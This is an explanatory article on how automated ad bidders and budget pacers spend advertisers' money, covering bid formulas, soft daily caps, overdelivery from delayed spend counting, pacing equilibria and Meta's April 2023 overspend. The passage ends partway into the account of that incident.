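# What automated ad bidding teaches about overseeing AI agents that spend money

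## How an automated bidder spends an advertiser's money

In automated bidding, or autobidding, an advertiser sets only a goal and some limits, and software called an autobidder places the bids in online ad auctions. The company that sells the ad space, such as Google or Meta, is called the platform. An advertiser might ask for as many sales as possible this month on a budget of $10,000, at an average cost of no more than $20 per sale. The autobidder turns that instruction into a separate bid for each ad slot that comes up, and no one reviews the bids first.

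Advertisers used to do this work by hand, typically entering one bid for each group of search keywords. Caragiannis, Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026) write in *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* that platforms began bidding for advertisers because the auctions and constraints had become too numerous for advertisers to manage directly.

Software now helps decide how a large part of the world's advertising money is spent, though the published figures measure different things. The advertising group Dentsu projects in *Global Ad Spend Forecasts* (2026) that advertisers will spend $1.06 trillion in 2026, and that by 2028 algorithms will be "significantly involved in the buying decision" for 75% of all ad spending. Its figure for 2026 is nearly 72%, as reported in Spot and Web's *Pubblicità mondiale oltre i mille miliardi di dollari* (2026), but that covers everything handled through automated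 systems and digital platforms, which is much more than autobidding. Google states in its undated *Deliver better results with automated bidding* that more than 80% of its advertisers use automated bidding, but the share of money may differ a lot. Meta's numbers come closest to a share of spending. The trade news site PPC Land (2026) reported that Advantage+, Meta's suite for automating the choice of audience, placement and budget split, passed an annual rate of $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That is roughly a third of Meta's ad revenue, which was $59.36 billion that quarter, or about $237 billion a year.

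Advertisers have spent money through autobidders for many years, too fast for people to review individual purchases. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues at Google, cites algorithms for bidding under a budget from as early as 2008. This history is useful to people who now have to design controls for AI agents with budgets.

### From page load to charge

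Suppose a shoe retailer will pay an average of $20 for each online sale. Someone searches for "leather boots" on a phone. Before the results appear, the platform auctions the ad slot among advertisers whose campaigns fit the search. Meta runs a similar auction whenever a user opens Facebook or Instagram, which by the company's count happens billions of times a day, according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*.

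The retailer's autobidder has to estimate how likely this person is to buy after clicking. A conversion is the industry's term for the sale, sign-up or other action that an advertiser pays to bring about. A machine-learning model predicts the chance of a conversion from what the platform can observe at that moment. Google's *About Smart Bidding*, the guide to its main family of autobidders, lists the device, the city, the local time, the browser, earlier visits to the retailer's site and the exact wording of the search. A person who types "leather boots" is a better prospect for a shoe shop than one who types "boot repairs", even if both searches match the keyword "boots".

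Suppose the model puts the chance at 2%. Fifty such clicks should produce one sale, so the retailer can afford a fiftieth of $20 for each of them:

0.02 × $20 = $0.40 per click.

The $20 here is a target CPA (cost per action), an instruction to keep the average cost per conversion at or below that amount. If the campaign is spending its money too fast, the autobidder can lower all of the campaign's bids at once by applying a pacing multiplier. A multiplier of 0.8 lowers the $0.40 bid to $0.32, and lowers the bid for a click with a 5% chance of a sale from $1.00 to $0.80. Meta's *Bidding overview* describes its version of the calculation, which combines the advertiser's bid strategy, its bid amount and the probability of the desired result into an "effective bid".

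The platform then ranks the competing ads on more than their bids, so a lower bid can win. Meta also considers the ad's quality and how likely the user is to engage with it. On Google's Display Network, which places ads on other companies' sites, the ranking also depends on a quality score and the campaign's goals, according to Google's *About the Display Network ad auction*. If quality is set aside, two pricing rules cover most of what the research discusses.

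In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the retailer bids $0.40 and its nearest rival bids $0.30, the retailer pays $0.40 under the first rule and $0.30 under the second.

A sensible bidder behaves differently under the two rules. Under the second-price rule, the retailer's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. If a click is worth $0.40 to the retailer, bidding $0.50 adds only wins that cost between $0.40 and $0.50, all at a loss. Bidding $0.32 means missing clicks that it could have won profitably at $0.35. The best bid is therefore the true value, and economists call an auction with this property truthful. Under the first-price rule, a retailer that bids the full value gains nothing by winning, so it has to guess how far below that value it can bid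 and still win. Google moved its ad exchange, a marketplace where many publishers sell ad space, to first-price auctions in 2019.

The retailer wins the auction, the ad appears, and the person clicks. In many search campaigns, the advertiser pays for that click. In others, the advertiser pays a price per thousand showings of the ad, known as the CPM. Google also lets some Display advertisers pay only when a conversion occurs.

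The sale may come days later on the retailer's own website, where the platform can't detect it unless the retailer has installed conversion tracking. Google requires this tracking for its Smart Bidding strategies. When the retailer's site reports a sale, the platform looks for an ad to credit within a fixed period before the sale, called the conversion window. For some video campaigns, Google credits an ad if someone watches it for at least ten seconds and buys from the website within three days. The platform then uses the credited sale as data for its next prediction.

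The bidder spends the money before anyone has evidence of whether it was well spent. If the model predicted a 2% chance of a sale and the true chance was 1%, the retailer paid up to $40 per sale, even though every bid looked correct when the bidder placed it.

### What the advertiser hands over and what it keeps

Automated bidding software sets every individual bid for the advertiser. *Explaining AI marketing* (Rijo, 2026) says the advertiser provides an objective, a budget and a set of constraints, and the software decides the specifics within them. The advertiser can also pause the campaign.

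The limits restrict different things. A budget cap limits total spending over a period. It is hard if spending can never exceed it and soft if the platform allows some excess. A cost cap limits the price paid per result but not the total, so a campaign with a $20 cost cap and no budget cap could spend any amount as long as it kept getting sales at a cost of $20. Meta's *Bid Strategy* describes its cost cap as applying to the actual cost of a result. Meta also offers a bid cap, which limits what the system may bid, for instance to $3.

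A target CPA controls the cost of each purchase less strictly than a cost cap. According to Google's *About Target CPA bidding*, some conversions may cost more than the target and some less, and the system tries to keep the average at the target. Google attributes misses to changes in the advertiser's website or ads, stronger competition, and conversion rates that differ from the predicted ones. It recommends judging results over a period with at least 30 conversions. At $20 in advertising per sale and a 2% conversion rate, the shoe retailer would spend $600 and need about 1,500 clicks before it could judge the autobidder. A small business might take months to reach 30 sales.

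The advertiser also decides which actions count as conversions. This matters as much as any of the monetary limits, because the autobidder optimizes for whatever actions the advertiser selects. If a retailer counts newsletter sign-ups equally with sales, the autobidder will buy sign-ups whenever they are cheaper.

Advertisers have finer controls, but ad platforms are discouraging or removing some of them. Google lets an advertiser raise its target CPA on mobile phones, for example by 40%, from $10 to $14, or exclude phones altogether. It advises against setting a maximum bid with a target CPA. It offers that setting only for strategies that can cover several campaigns, and the maximum applies only in search auctions. Rijo reports that Microsoft planned to remove maximum cost-per-click fields from new automated campaigns on 1 October 2026, and that OpenAI made automated bidding the default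 for new groups of ads in ChatGPT in mid-August. A platform can also change how its software bids while an advertiser's settings stay the same. On 17 August 2026, Google began updating how its systems bid for campaigns that are short of budget, and warned advertisers with a target CPA to expect temporary fluctuations.

The autobidder may belong to the platform or to a third party, such as an advertising agency or an independent technology firm. Several parties can be involved in one purchase. The retailer gives a budget to an agency, an employee there types a target into Google's interface, and Google's autobidder bids in Google's auction. The description of what the retailer wants gets shorter at each step. A platform that owns the autobidder can also use signals it shares with no one else, as Google does with Smart Bidding. It also collects the money the autobidder spends, which creates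 a conflict of interest that an independent firm would not have in the same form.

### The problem an autobidder solves

Aggarwal and colleagues set out the autobidder's task as a constrained optimisation. Number the available ad slots *j* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let *v*ⱼ be the predicted conversion value of slot *j*, which is just the chance of a sale if all sales count the same. Let *p*ⱼ be the slot's price, and let *x*ⱼ equal 1 if the autobidder buys the slot and 0 if it does not. With a budget *B* and a target CPA of *T*, the task is

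$$\max \sum_j x_j v_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j x_j p_j \le B \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_j x_j p_j \le T \sum_j x_j v_j .$$

The first limit is the budget constraint. The second, the return constraint, keeps total spending at or below $20 for each expected sale. An advertiser whose sales differ in size can instead set a target ROAS (return on ad spend), which tells the bidder to keep average sales value per dollar of ad spend at or above a stated ratio. The mathematics is the same either way.

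In a second-price auction, an autobidder needs only one number to set its bids for every slot. If it could see all the prices in advance, its best plan would be to sort the slots by price per expected sale, *p*ⱼ/*v*ⱼ, and buy from the cheapest upwards until it reached one of its limits. If the cut-off is *k* dollars per expected sale, this means buying every slot whose price is below *k* × *v*ⱼ. Bidding *k* × *v*ⱼ for each slot wins exactly those slots, because the autobidder wins whenever the best rival bid, which is also the price, is lower than its own. It therefore doesn't need to see any price before it bids.

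The survey derives the cut-off from the two limits:

$$b_j = \frac{1 + T\alpha_T}{\alpha_T + \alpha_B}\; v_j .$$

Here *b*ⱼ is the bid, *α*_B is the number of extra sales that one more dollar of budget would bring, and *α*_T is the number that one dollar of slack in the return constraint would bring. A limit that does not bind has an alpha of zero. The fraction is the same for every slot, so the bidder only has to multiply each predicted value by one constant.

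The formula has a consequence that an advertiser might not expect. When the budget is ample and only the target binds, the bid comes to (*T* + 1/*α*_T) × *v*ⱼ, which is above the $0.40 of the simple calculation. An invented market shows why. The shoe retailer can buy three batches of 1,000 clicks in second-price auctions, each click with a 2% chance of a sale:

| Batch | Price per click | Total cost | Expected sales | Cost per sale |
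|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.20 | $200 | 20 | $10 |
| B | $0.36 | $360 | 20 | $18 |
| C | $0.60 | $600 | 20 | $30 |

A bid of $0.40 wins A and B, which bring in 40 sales for $560, or $14 each. That is well within the target, and the autobidder has to get as many sales as the target allows. So it raises the multiplier past 1.5, bids a little over $0.60, and wins C as well. The campaign now has 60 sales for $1,160, an average of $19.33. The retailer's report shows a campaign on target. The last 20 sales cost $30 each, but the report doesn't show this unless someone breaks down the average.

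If a sale is worth exactly $20 to the retailer, those last 20 sales lost it $200, cutting its profit from $240 with A and B to $40 with all three. An autobidder built to maximise profit would have stopped at $0.40. Economists call this type a utility maximiser and the type that bought batch C a value maximiser. *The Landscape of Auto-Bidding Auctions* (Balseiro, Deng and colleagues, 2021) describes utility maximisation as the standard assumption in economic theory and value maximisation as the objective that was becoming prevalent in advertising markets. Aggarwal and colleagues' explanation for the shift is that a profit maximiser needs the money value of a conversion, which many advertisers find hard to state. An acceptable average cost is easier to name. The autobidder bought batch C because it was given that kind of target, and it was working correctly.

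A budget cap lowers bids instead. With only $200 to spend, the retailer's autobidder has to drop batch B, and the multiplier of 0.8 does this by lowering its bid to $0.32, below a rival's $0.36. For a profit maximiser with a budget, the survey gives the bid as *v*ⱼ/(1 + *α*_B), with *v*ⱼ now in dollars and *α*_B now in extra profit per extra dollar of budget. The multiplier, 1/(1 + *α*_B), can never exceed 1. A multiplier of 0.8 corresponds to an *α*_B of 0.25, meaning that another dollar of budget would have earned 25 cents of profit.

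The argument for a single multiplier depends on the second-price rule. In a first-price auction, the retailer would pay its full $0.40 bid for every click in batch A, where a little over $0.20 would have won. The best bid there depends on what rivals are likely to offer for each slot, and Aggarwal and colleagues note that it is no longer a fixed proportion of value. Multipliers are still common, however. Caragiannis and colleagues call them a dominant approach to autobidding and analyse a first-price market in which the platform gives each advertiser a multiplier between 0 and 1, and exactly 1 if the advertiser has budget left over. At the resulting prices, each advertiser gets the best set of ads its budget can buy, if it takes those prices as given.

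All of this assumes that the autobidder has the right multiplier, which depends on auctions that have not happened yet. In practice, the software estimates the multiplier from past data and corrects it as the budget is spent. In most of the research models, bidding stops when the budget runs out, but commercial platforms enforce an advertiser's daily budget less strictly.

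## How daily budgets are paced, and why they are exceeded

Google may charge an advertiser with a $100 daily budget up to $200 in one day, because it treats the budget as an average and labels the setting "average daily budget". Google's *About spending limits* caps spending for most campaigns at twice that budget in a day and 30.4 times (365 days divided by 12) in a month. An advertiser who enters $100 has therefore agreed to spend up to $3,040 a month.

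### What one day's spending may reach

Campaigns can exceed even these limits, but Google covers the excess. Its systems should stop a campaign at the daily limit, but in rare cases they don't detect the excess right away. In Google's example, a campaign with a $10 daily budget receives $23 worth of clicks on a busy day, and Google records a "served cost" of $23 and a "billed cost" of $20. Likewise, a campaign that runs up $310 against a monthly limit of $304 costs the advertiser $304. Google's *About overdelivery and your average daily budget* describes the adjustment as an automatic credit. Overdelivery is the industry's term for ads delivered, or money spent, beyond the budget for a period, and Google uses it even for days when spending exceeds the daily budget but stays within the doubled limit.

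Campaigns that pay only for conversions have a monthly limit but no daily one. When an advertiser changes a campaign's budget, Google recalculates the monthly limit as the amount already spent plus the new daily budget times the calendar days remaining. Suppose an advertiser starts September at $10 a day and doubles the budget on the 16th. If the campaign had run at its daily limit of $20, twice the original budget, it would have spent 15 × $20 = $300 by then, and the new monthly limit would allow another 15 × $20 = $300. The rules therefore permit $600 for the month, against $450 if the campaign spent exactly its stated budget each day, though spending that much is unlikely.

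Meta used to let a campaign exceed its daily budget by up to 25%. In October 2025 it began raising this limit to 75%, starting with some accounts (Jain, 2025, *Introducing Graph API v24.0 and Marketing API v24.0*). Meta will not spend more than seven times the daily budget in a calendar week, from Sunday to Saturday. For a campaign shorter than seven days, the limit is the daily budget times the number of days. Some of Meta's documentation still gives the old figure. *Budgets*, updated a month after the increase was announced, gives 25%, or a maximum of $12.50 a day on a $10 budget, while the changelog, *Version 24.0* (2025), still gave 75% after an update in May 2026.

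Meta sets these ceilings in its announcement and developer documentation, but does not promise there to credit advertisers for spending above them. This matters when the system fails, as it did on 23 April 2023. Advertisers who want a firmer limit can choose a lifetime budget, which covers the whole run of a set of ads. With a $250 lifetime budget over five days, Meta may spend $75 on one day and $25 on the next, but it promises not to charge more than $250 in total unless the advertiser changes the delivery settings.

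OpenAI has similar rules for ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Daily budgets* sets a maximum spend of twice the daily budget in a day and seven times the daily budget in a week. If an advertiser raises the budget during the day, the maximum for that day is twice the highest budget entered.

| Platform | Most in one day on a $100 budget | Ceiling over a longer period | Days at the daily maximum before the ceiling stops the campaign |
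|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $200 | $3,040 a month | About 15 |
| Meta | $175 | $700 a week | 4 |
| OpenAI | $200 | $700 a week | 3.5 |

### Why the daily cap is soft

The platforms say they exceed daily budgets because demand varies from day to day. Google says it spends more on days with heavy traffic, when clicks and conversions are more likely, and less on quiet ones. Meta refers to days with "better opportunities".

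Letting an autobidder spend more on busy days and less on quiet ones can buy more sales for the same money. Suppose the shoe retailer has a budget of $100 a day. On Saturday it could buy up to 20 sales for $10 of advertising each. On Monday only four sales are available at that price, and any more cost $30 each. Under a hard daily cap, the retailer gets ten sales on Saturday and six on Monday, or 16 for $200. If the autobidder may spend $160 on Saturday and $40 on Monday, it gets 20 sales for the same $200. The gain comes from using the single cut-off in the autobidder's formula on both days. A budget buys the most sales when the highest acceptable price per expected sale is the same every day, and a hard daily cap forces that price up on quiet days and down on busy ones.

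Averaging also benefits the platform. Under a hard cap, a retailer that refused to pay $30 per sale would leave $60 of Monday's budget unspent, and the platform could never collect it. With averaging, the platform can spend that $60 on Saturday's ads.

Advertisers objected when Google introduced the doubling rule in 2017. The trade news site Search Engine Land reported that Google notified them after the change had taken effect, that they could not decline it, and that it was "not going over well". Since advertisers would not pay for spending above the monthly limit, the site mainly questioned why Google offered only daily budgets if it meant to manage spending by the month. Google still doesn't let advertisers opt out of overdelivery, use the average daily budget as a daily cap, or set a fixed monthly budget. An advertiser can have reasons for a daily limit that the platform can't observe.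 For example, a plumber who can take only five calls a day would lose business if ten came on Monday and none on Tuesday. When Meta raised its own allowance, the advertising trainer Jon Loomer expected confusion but thought results might improve (*Updates to Meta Ads Budgeting*, Jon Loomer Digital).

Advertisers had a stronger complaint in 2026, when Google changed its system to pace spending toward the full monthly limit even if ads ran only on certain days of the week. Some advertisers had relied on such schedules to hold down their spending. With a $100 daily budget and ads from Monday to Thursday, an advertiser could expect to spend about $1,700 a month (17 active days at $100), according to PPC Land's *Google Ads budget pacing with ad scheduling*. The monthly limit was already $3,040, but Google's system had not paced spending to reach it. Google announced the change to advertisers by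 email in February, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Updates Budget Pacing For Ad Scheduling* (2026) reproduced the message. Google later moved the start date from 1 March to 1 June.

Google now aims to spend $3,040 on the same campaign, 79% more than before, although the advertiser has changed nothing and Google has kept both of its limits. The agency Cypress North told readers in *Google Updates Ad Scheduling Budget Pacing* that ad scheduling "isn't your budget bodyguard anymore." Advertisers like this one had mistaken the $1,700 at which spending used to stop for a limit, but Google had never promised to keep stopping there. To bring spending back to $1,700, this advertiser would have to lower the daily budget to about $56.

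### Holding a campaign to its plan

The platform still has to spread each advertiser's budget over the day. *Budget pacing for targeted online advertisements at LinkedIn* (2014) explains that if the platform ignores budgets when it runs each auction, the advertisers with the best-performing ads win early, run out of money and miss the rest of the day. The platform then sells the later slots without its strongest bidders.

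A pacing system, or pacer, starts from a plan for how much of the budget the campaign should have spent by each point in the day. *Smart Fast Finish* (2025), a paper on pacing at the delivery company DoorDash, reports that LinkedIn's plan used up the budget in 22 hours. If money remained for the last two hours, LinkedIn's system removed all pacing and spent it as fast as it could. A pacer can slow a campaign that is ahead of its plan in two main ways.

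The pacer can skip some auctions, which is called throttling. In effect, it enters the ad in each auction with a certain probability. It can also enter every auction but lower its bids by applying the pacing multiplier. Yahoo's *Mystique* (2024) describes skipping auctions as the traditional method. Meta lowers bids instead. Under its standard setting, according to Meta's *Pacing and Scheduling*, it enters an ad in every relevant auction and adjusts the bid over the day.

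The two methods can produce different numbers of sales from the same budget. Suppose the shoe retailer has $200 to spend on batches A and B, which each offer 1,000 clicks, at $0.20 per click in A and $0.36 in B. Buying both batches would cost $560, so a throttling pacer enters about 36% of the auctions at random. It gets about 357 clicks from each batch and 14 sales in total, at about $14 of ad spending per sale. A bid-scaling pacer with a multiplier of 0.8 wins only batch A and gets 20 sales at $10 each. It gets more sales because lowering the bid gives up the most expensive clicks first, while throttling skips auctions regardless of price. However, throttling leaves the advertiser's bid unchanged, which may suit someone who chose that bid deliberately.

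The pacer can't know at midnight that 0.8 is the right multiplier, so it corrects a guess as the money goes out. Santiago Balseiro and Yonatan Gur published a rule for this in 2019, which they called adaptive pacing. It starts from the profit maximiser's bid formula and, after each auction *t*, updates its estimate of *α*, the extra profit from one more dollar of budget:

$$b_t = \frac{v_t}{1+\alpha_t}, \qquad \alpha_{t+1} = \max\{0,\; \alpha_t + \varepsilon\,(z_t - \rho)\}.$$

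Here *z*ₜ is what the campaign paid in auction *t*, which is zero if it lost. The planned spending per auction, *ρ*, is the budget divided by the expected number of auctions. The step size *ε* sets how strongly the pacer reacts. If the campaign pays more than planned, *α* rises and the next bid falls, and the reverse happens if it pays less. The full rule also caps *α* and limits each bid to the money left.

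Suppose the retailer has $200 for 2,000 auctions, so that *ρ* is $0.10, and that *ε* is 0.1 and *α* starts at 0.25. A click worth $0.40 gets a bid of $0.32. The retailer wins it and pays $0.30, which is $0.20 more than the planned $0.10. The pacer raises *α* by 0.02 to 0.27, and the next bid for a click of the same value is about $0.315. If the retailer had lost, *α* would have dropped to 0.24 and the bid would have risen to about $0.323. A win at this price moves *α* twice as far as a loss does, so the bids level off when the retailer wins one auction in three. At $0.30 per win, that averages $0.10 per auction, or $200 over the day.

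The rule needs a good forecast of traffic, but no knowledge of rivals' bids or future prices. If 4,000 auctions arrive instead of 2,000, a pacer that spends $0.10 on each runs out of money halfway through. An hourly plan like LinkedIn's corrects for this, since a surge in auctions puts the campaign's spending ahead of schedule.

If the step size *ε* is tiny, the pacer might take hours to react to a surge, but if it is large, a single expensive click makes the bids jump. Changing a budget also disturbs pacing, because Meta's system has to find the best bid again and bids poorly in the meantime. Meta advises advertisers to change budgets or bids no more than two or three times a day, and early in the day.

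### Money spent but not yet counted

The update rule assumes that the pacer's record of spending is up to date, but in a real ad system that information arrives late. A phone has to report that the ad appeared or that the user clicked, one set of servers has to add up the charges, and other servers have to receive notice that the campaign has reached its limit. Ads already sent to phones can still produce charges after that.

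The possible excess is easy to bound. Let *B* be the limit and *τ* the moment when the true total reaches it. Let *D* be the whole delay from a charge arising to the system acting on it, including the time it takes for spending to stop. The campaign then keeps spending until *τ* + *D*. If it spends at a rate *r*(*t*) that never exceeds *R*, the excess is

$$E = \int_{\tau}^{\tau + D} r(t)\,dt \;\le\; R \times D .$$

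If a campaign spends at most $10 a minute and its controls take 15 minutes to stop it, it can overshoot its budget by up to $150. If a fault or a sudden surge makes it spend ten times as fast, it can overshoot by up to $1,500.

The bound does not depend on the size of the budget, so an excess of $150 that is minor for a campaign with $10,000 a day is three times the daily budget of a campaign with $50. A designer who needs a hard limit of $1,000 can order the stop early, when the recorded total reaches $850. This does not work if the campaign spends $100 a minute, because the excess could reach $1,500 and the system could pass the limit before it had recorded a single charge. The designer then has to cap the rate of spending or shorten the delay. To keep the excess under $50 with a 15-minute delay, the campaign must never spend more than $3.33 a minute.

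The calculation also depends on *D* having a maximum. If the counting system breaks down and records no charges, the stop order is never sent.

Engineers at Pinterest worked through the same problem in *Using Kafka Streams API for Predictive Budgeting*, an article on the site of the data-streaming company Confluent. Their imaginary advertiser pays $0.10 each time its ad appears and has a budget of $100, enough for 1,000 appearances. Because the system counts each appearance five minutes late, the ad appears 1,100 times. The advertiser still pays only $100, so the platform has given away 100 appearances it could have sold to someone else.

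At an even pace, this campaign would have shown only three or four ads in five minutes. To show 100, it must have been running almost 30 times faster than its daily average when it reached its budget. Good pacing spreads out the spending and also reduces overshoot, because a well-paced campaign is spending slowly when it reaches its limit. LinkedIn doesn't pace spending in the final two hours, which raises the risk of overshoot. If a campaign has $20 left and can spend $10 a minute without pacing, the money lasts two minutes, and a 15-minute delay in stopping the campaign lets it spend another $150. Meta's "accelerated delivery" option, meant for flash sales and live events, also removes the pacing adjustments and can exhaust a budget before the day ends.

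Faster counting can't solve the whole problem, because users can still click ads already in their feeds after the budget is spent. In another of Pinterest's hypothetical examples, an advertiser pays $2 per click on a $100 budget. The fiftieth click uses up the budget, but users click ads already in their feeds ten more times, and the advertiser gets those clicks free. Pinterest's solution was to estimate what such ads will cost before anyone clicks. For each ad it sends out, the system multiplies the price per click by the chance that the user will see the ad and the chance that a user who sees it will click. The total of these amounts is called "inflight spend", and the system stops sending the ad when recorded spend plus inflight spend exceeds the daily budget.

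Suppose users see 80% of the ads sent out and click on 5% of those they see. Each ad has an expected cost of $2 × 0.8 × 0.05 = $0.08, so 500 ads have an expected cost of $40, and the system stops once the recorded spend passes $60. If the clicks are independent, those 500 ads will produce 20 clicks on average, with a standard deviation of more than four. Even if the probabilities are exactly right, the final bill will often miss the budget by $9 or so in either direction. To overshoot less often, a platform would have to stop earlier, which would leave money unspent on many days.

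Pinterest aimed to get each ad's expected cost to its servers less than 10 seconds after the ad went out. At $100 a minute, a 10-second delay allows about $17 of spending, compared with $1,500 for a 15-minute delay. Pinterest's engineers report that the system "significantly reduced" overdelivery, but give no figure. In a talk hosted by Confluent, Reddit's engineers also said that delayed spending data was an important factor in overdelivery, and that overdelivery fell sharply after they replaced a system that processed data in batches.

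According to these accounts, Pinterest and Google both absorb the cost of overdelivery, which gives them a reason to shorten the delay. A platform that could bill the advertiser for the excess would have much less reason to do so.

Delayed reports also make the pacer less steady. Suppose a campaign is overspending and the pacer lowers its bids to the right level. For the next 15 minutes it still receives reports of the earlier overspending, so it keeps lowering the bids. By the time the reports improve, the bids are too low and the campaign falls behind its plan. The pacer then raises the bids too far. Smaller bid changes reduce these swings but slow the response to a real surge.

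### Many pacers in one market

In a real auction, prices depend on the bids of rivals, many of whom also use pacers, rather than being set from outside as assumed so far. When one pacer lowers its bids, its rivals pay less and fall behind their spending plans, so they raise their own bids. Researchers ask whether these adjustments ever stop.

Such a resting point is called a pacing equilibrium. Afiouni and Kroer (2026), in *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms*, describe it as a set of multipliers, one for each advertiser, at which every advertiser stays within its budget and no multiplier is below 1 unless the budget requires it. Its properties depend heavily on the pricing rule. In first-price auctions for single ad slots, an equilibrium always exists, the multipliers are essentially unique, and a computer can find them efficiently. In second-price auctions, there can be several equilibria,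 and finding one can be computationally hard.

Two identical budgets can produce unequal results, even in a small invented market. A boot shop and a sandal shop each have $40 to spend on 100 clicks from people searching for boots and 100 from people searching for sandals. Each shop values a click in its own category at $1.00 and one in the other category at $0.50. Under second-price rules, both shops can settle at a multiplier of 0.8. Each then bids $0.80 in its own category and $0.40 in the other, wins its own 100 clicks at $0.40, and spends exactly $40.

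The multipliers can also settle at 1 for the boot shop and 0.5 for the sandal shop. The sandal shop then bids only $0.25 for boot clicks, so the boot shop gets all 100 for $25. Both shops bid $0.50 for sandal clicks. If the ties split 80 to 20, the sandal shop spends its full $40 on 80 clicks, and the boot shop spends $10 on the other 20. In total, the boot shop gets clicks worth $110 to it for $35, and the sandal shop gets clicks worth $80 to it for $40. Neither pacer will change its multiplier, because the sandal shop has spent its budget exactly and the boot shop is already bidding in full. The reverse, with the sandal shop at 1 and the boot shop at 0.5, is also an equilibrium. Which one the market reaches may depend on where the multipliers started. Under first-price rules, the same market has a single equilibrium, with both multipliers at 0.4.

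Afiouni and Kroer extend the favourable first-price results to more realistic settings, such as pages with several ranked ad positions. They prove that a broad class of systems in which each advertiser pays its own scaled bid has a unique equilibrium, under certain mathematical conditions on the possible allocations and the advertisers' valuations. They also show that pacers that know only their own spending converge to an approximate equilibrium if payments respond strongly enough when all bids rise or fall together. Under a weaker condition, only the average of the multipliers over time is guaranteed to come close to equilibrium, so the multipliers themselves could keep moving. For both convergence results, they add small random changes to the bids to smooth out the jumps in spending that occur when a bid just passes a rival's.

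Finding an exact budget equilibrium is harder for the product listings that shopping sites sell. In *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping*, Hansen, Li and Nie (2026) study an auction that ranks products by bid and charges for each one the next lower bid from a different seller. A seller may enter many products and scales all its bids by one multiplier. Earlier hardness proofs needed markets with many separate second-price auctions, and an equilibrium can be found efficiently when the number of such auctions is fixed. They prove that the problem is hard even with a single shopping auction, because changing one multiplier can move several products in the ranking and alter the prices of other sellers' products.

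Finding an equilibrium in these markets is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method exists for all such problems. Finding an approximate equilibrium is also PPAD-hard, for every fixed level of approximation short of the one that makes the problem trivial. So there is probably no simple updating rule that pacers could use to reach an equilibrium quickly in every such market, because a computer could simulate the rule and solve the hard problem. The theorem concerns the worst case, though, and its proof uses elaborately constructed markets, so ordinary markets may be much easier.

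Even where an equilibrium exists, autobidders may never settle into it. In *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) study bidders that each have a target ROAS and no budget limit. The bidders compete for the same items in second-price auctions. Each scales all its bids by one multiplier, which it raises when its return is above target and lowers when its return is below. Leme, Piliouras and colleagues had shown in 2024 that such a system can fail to settle. They found quasiperiodic behaviour, which is like several cycles of different lengths running at once. The pattern never repeats exactly, but its structure makes it fairly predictable.

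The 2026 result is stronger. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that autobidders can imitate a wide range of other systems as closely as one likes, including Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit famous for its chaotic behaviour. The main obstacle was that bidders in these auctions tend to push each other down. A higher multiplier for one raises its rivals' prices, which lowers their returns and then their bids. To imitate the circuit, some bidders have to push others up. The proof therefore adds a helper bidder whose multiplier *m̄* follows the original bidder's multiplier *m* in reverse:

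$$\frac{d\bar m}{dt} = \lambda\,(3 - m - \bar m).$$

The helper's multiplier *m̄* stops changing when it equals 3 − *m*, and a large *λ* keeps it close to that value. When the original bidder's multiplier rises, the helper's falls, which lets a third bidder's rise. With enough helpers and carefully chosen items, values and minimum prices, the market behaves like the circuit. The researchers confirmed numerically that paths from nearly identical starting points separate exponentially fast.

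If the bidders adjust in separate steps, as real software does, two bidders and two items are enough for chaos. The researchers link this case to the logistic map, a textbook formula whose best-known chaotic form repeatedly replaces a number *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*). After eight steps, a starting value of 0.300 becomes 0.448, while 0.301 becomes 0.719. Even if a bidder in such a market followed its rule exactly, a small rounding error would make its later bids impossible to forecast. This simple market becomes chaotic only when the steps are large enough, so smaller adjustments might prevent chaos. Chaos under continuous adjustment doesn't depend on step size, but it requires the specially built market.

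Deployed systems differ from these models in many ways. The chaos paper assumes that each bidder predicts its values perfectly, that targets stay fixed and that the same items are sold repeatedly. A live platform has new users every hour, imperfect predictions, and advertisers who change their settings. Many exchanges have also moved to first-price auctions, where the theory of pacing is more favourable. None of these papers measures chaos on a live platform, and the bidders in the chaos paper have no budgets to exceed. On a real platform, instability would affect what an erratic bidder bought and when, but a budget cap would still limit its total spending, apart from any overspend caused by delays in counting.

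Anagnostides and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 showing that, under closely related updating rules, the market as a whole achieves at least half of the best possible "liquid welfare" even if the multipliers never settle. Liquid welfare is the total value that all advertisers receive, counting each one's value only up to the amount it can pay. The guarantee covers only the total, so a single advertiser could still do much worse than half.

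## Meta's overspending on 23 April 2023 and the failures that followed

In the early hours of Sunday 23 April 2023, Meta's ad system began spending many advertisers' money several times faster than usual, on ads that brought in almost no sales. One advertiser who typically spent $2,000 to $3,000 on a Sunday learned at 9 a.m. that Meta had spent $60,000, according to AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta's Overspending Glitch*. Two weeks later, AdExchanger's *How Meta Has (Or Hasn't) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error* put the total for all advertisers at tens of millions of dollars, and probably hundreds of millions, though Meta gave no figure.

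### From the first spike to the fix

In a status page notice reproduced in Value Added Resource's *Facebook Ads Glitch Sends Brands Into Panic* (2023), Meta wrote that the problem began at 1 a.m. Pacific time, or 4 a.m. Eastern. AdExchanger's *More Than A Bug?* puts the start about two hours earlier, with overspending from roughly 2 to 8 a.m. Eastern. By either account, much of the money was spent while most American customers were asleep.

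The fault mainly affected Facebook and, to a lesser extent, Instagram. Meta temporarily stopped serving ads on its Audience Network, which places ads in other companies' apps. Meta warned that the fault was most likely to affect campaigns optimised for app installs, Messenger conversations, return on ad spend or conversions outside Meta's sites.

Advertisers mostly paid more for each ad instead of getting more ads. In data on 3,000 advertisers from Varos, a data analytics firm, about 36% saw their CPMs at least double and another third saw "significant" increases, according to MediaPost's *Advertisers Advised To Pursue Meta For Refunds For Delivery, Overspend Glitch*. Silicon Republic reported that Triple Whale, an ecommerce data company, found average ad spending 147% above a typical Sunday across roughly 2,300 US shops, which is about two and a half times the usual amount. The advertiser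 who lost $60,000 was an extreme case, spending 20 to 30 times as much as usual.

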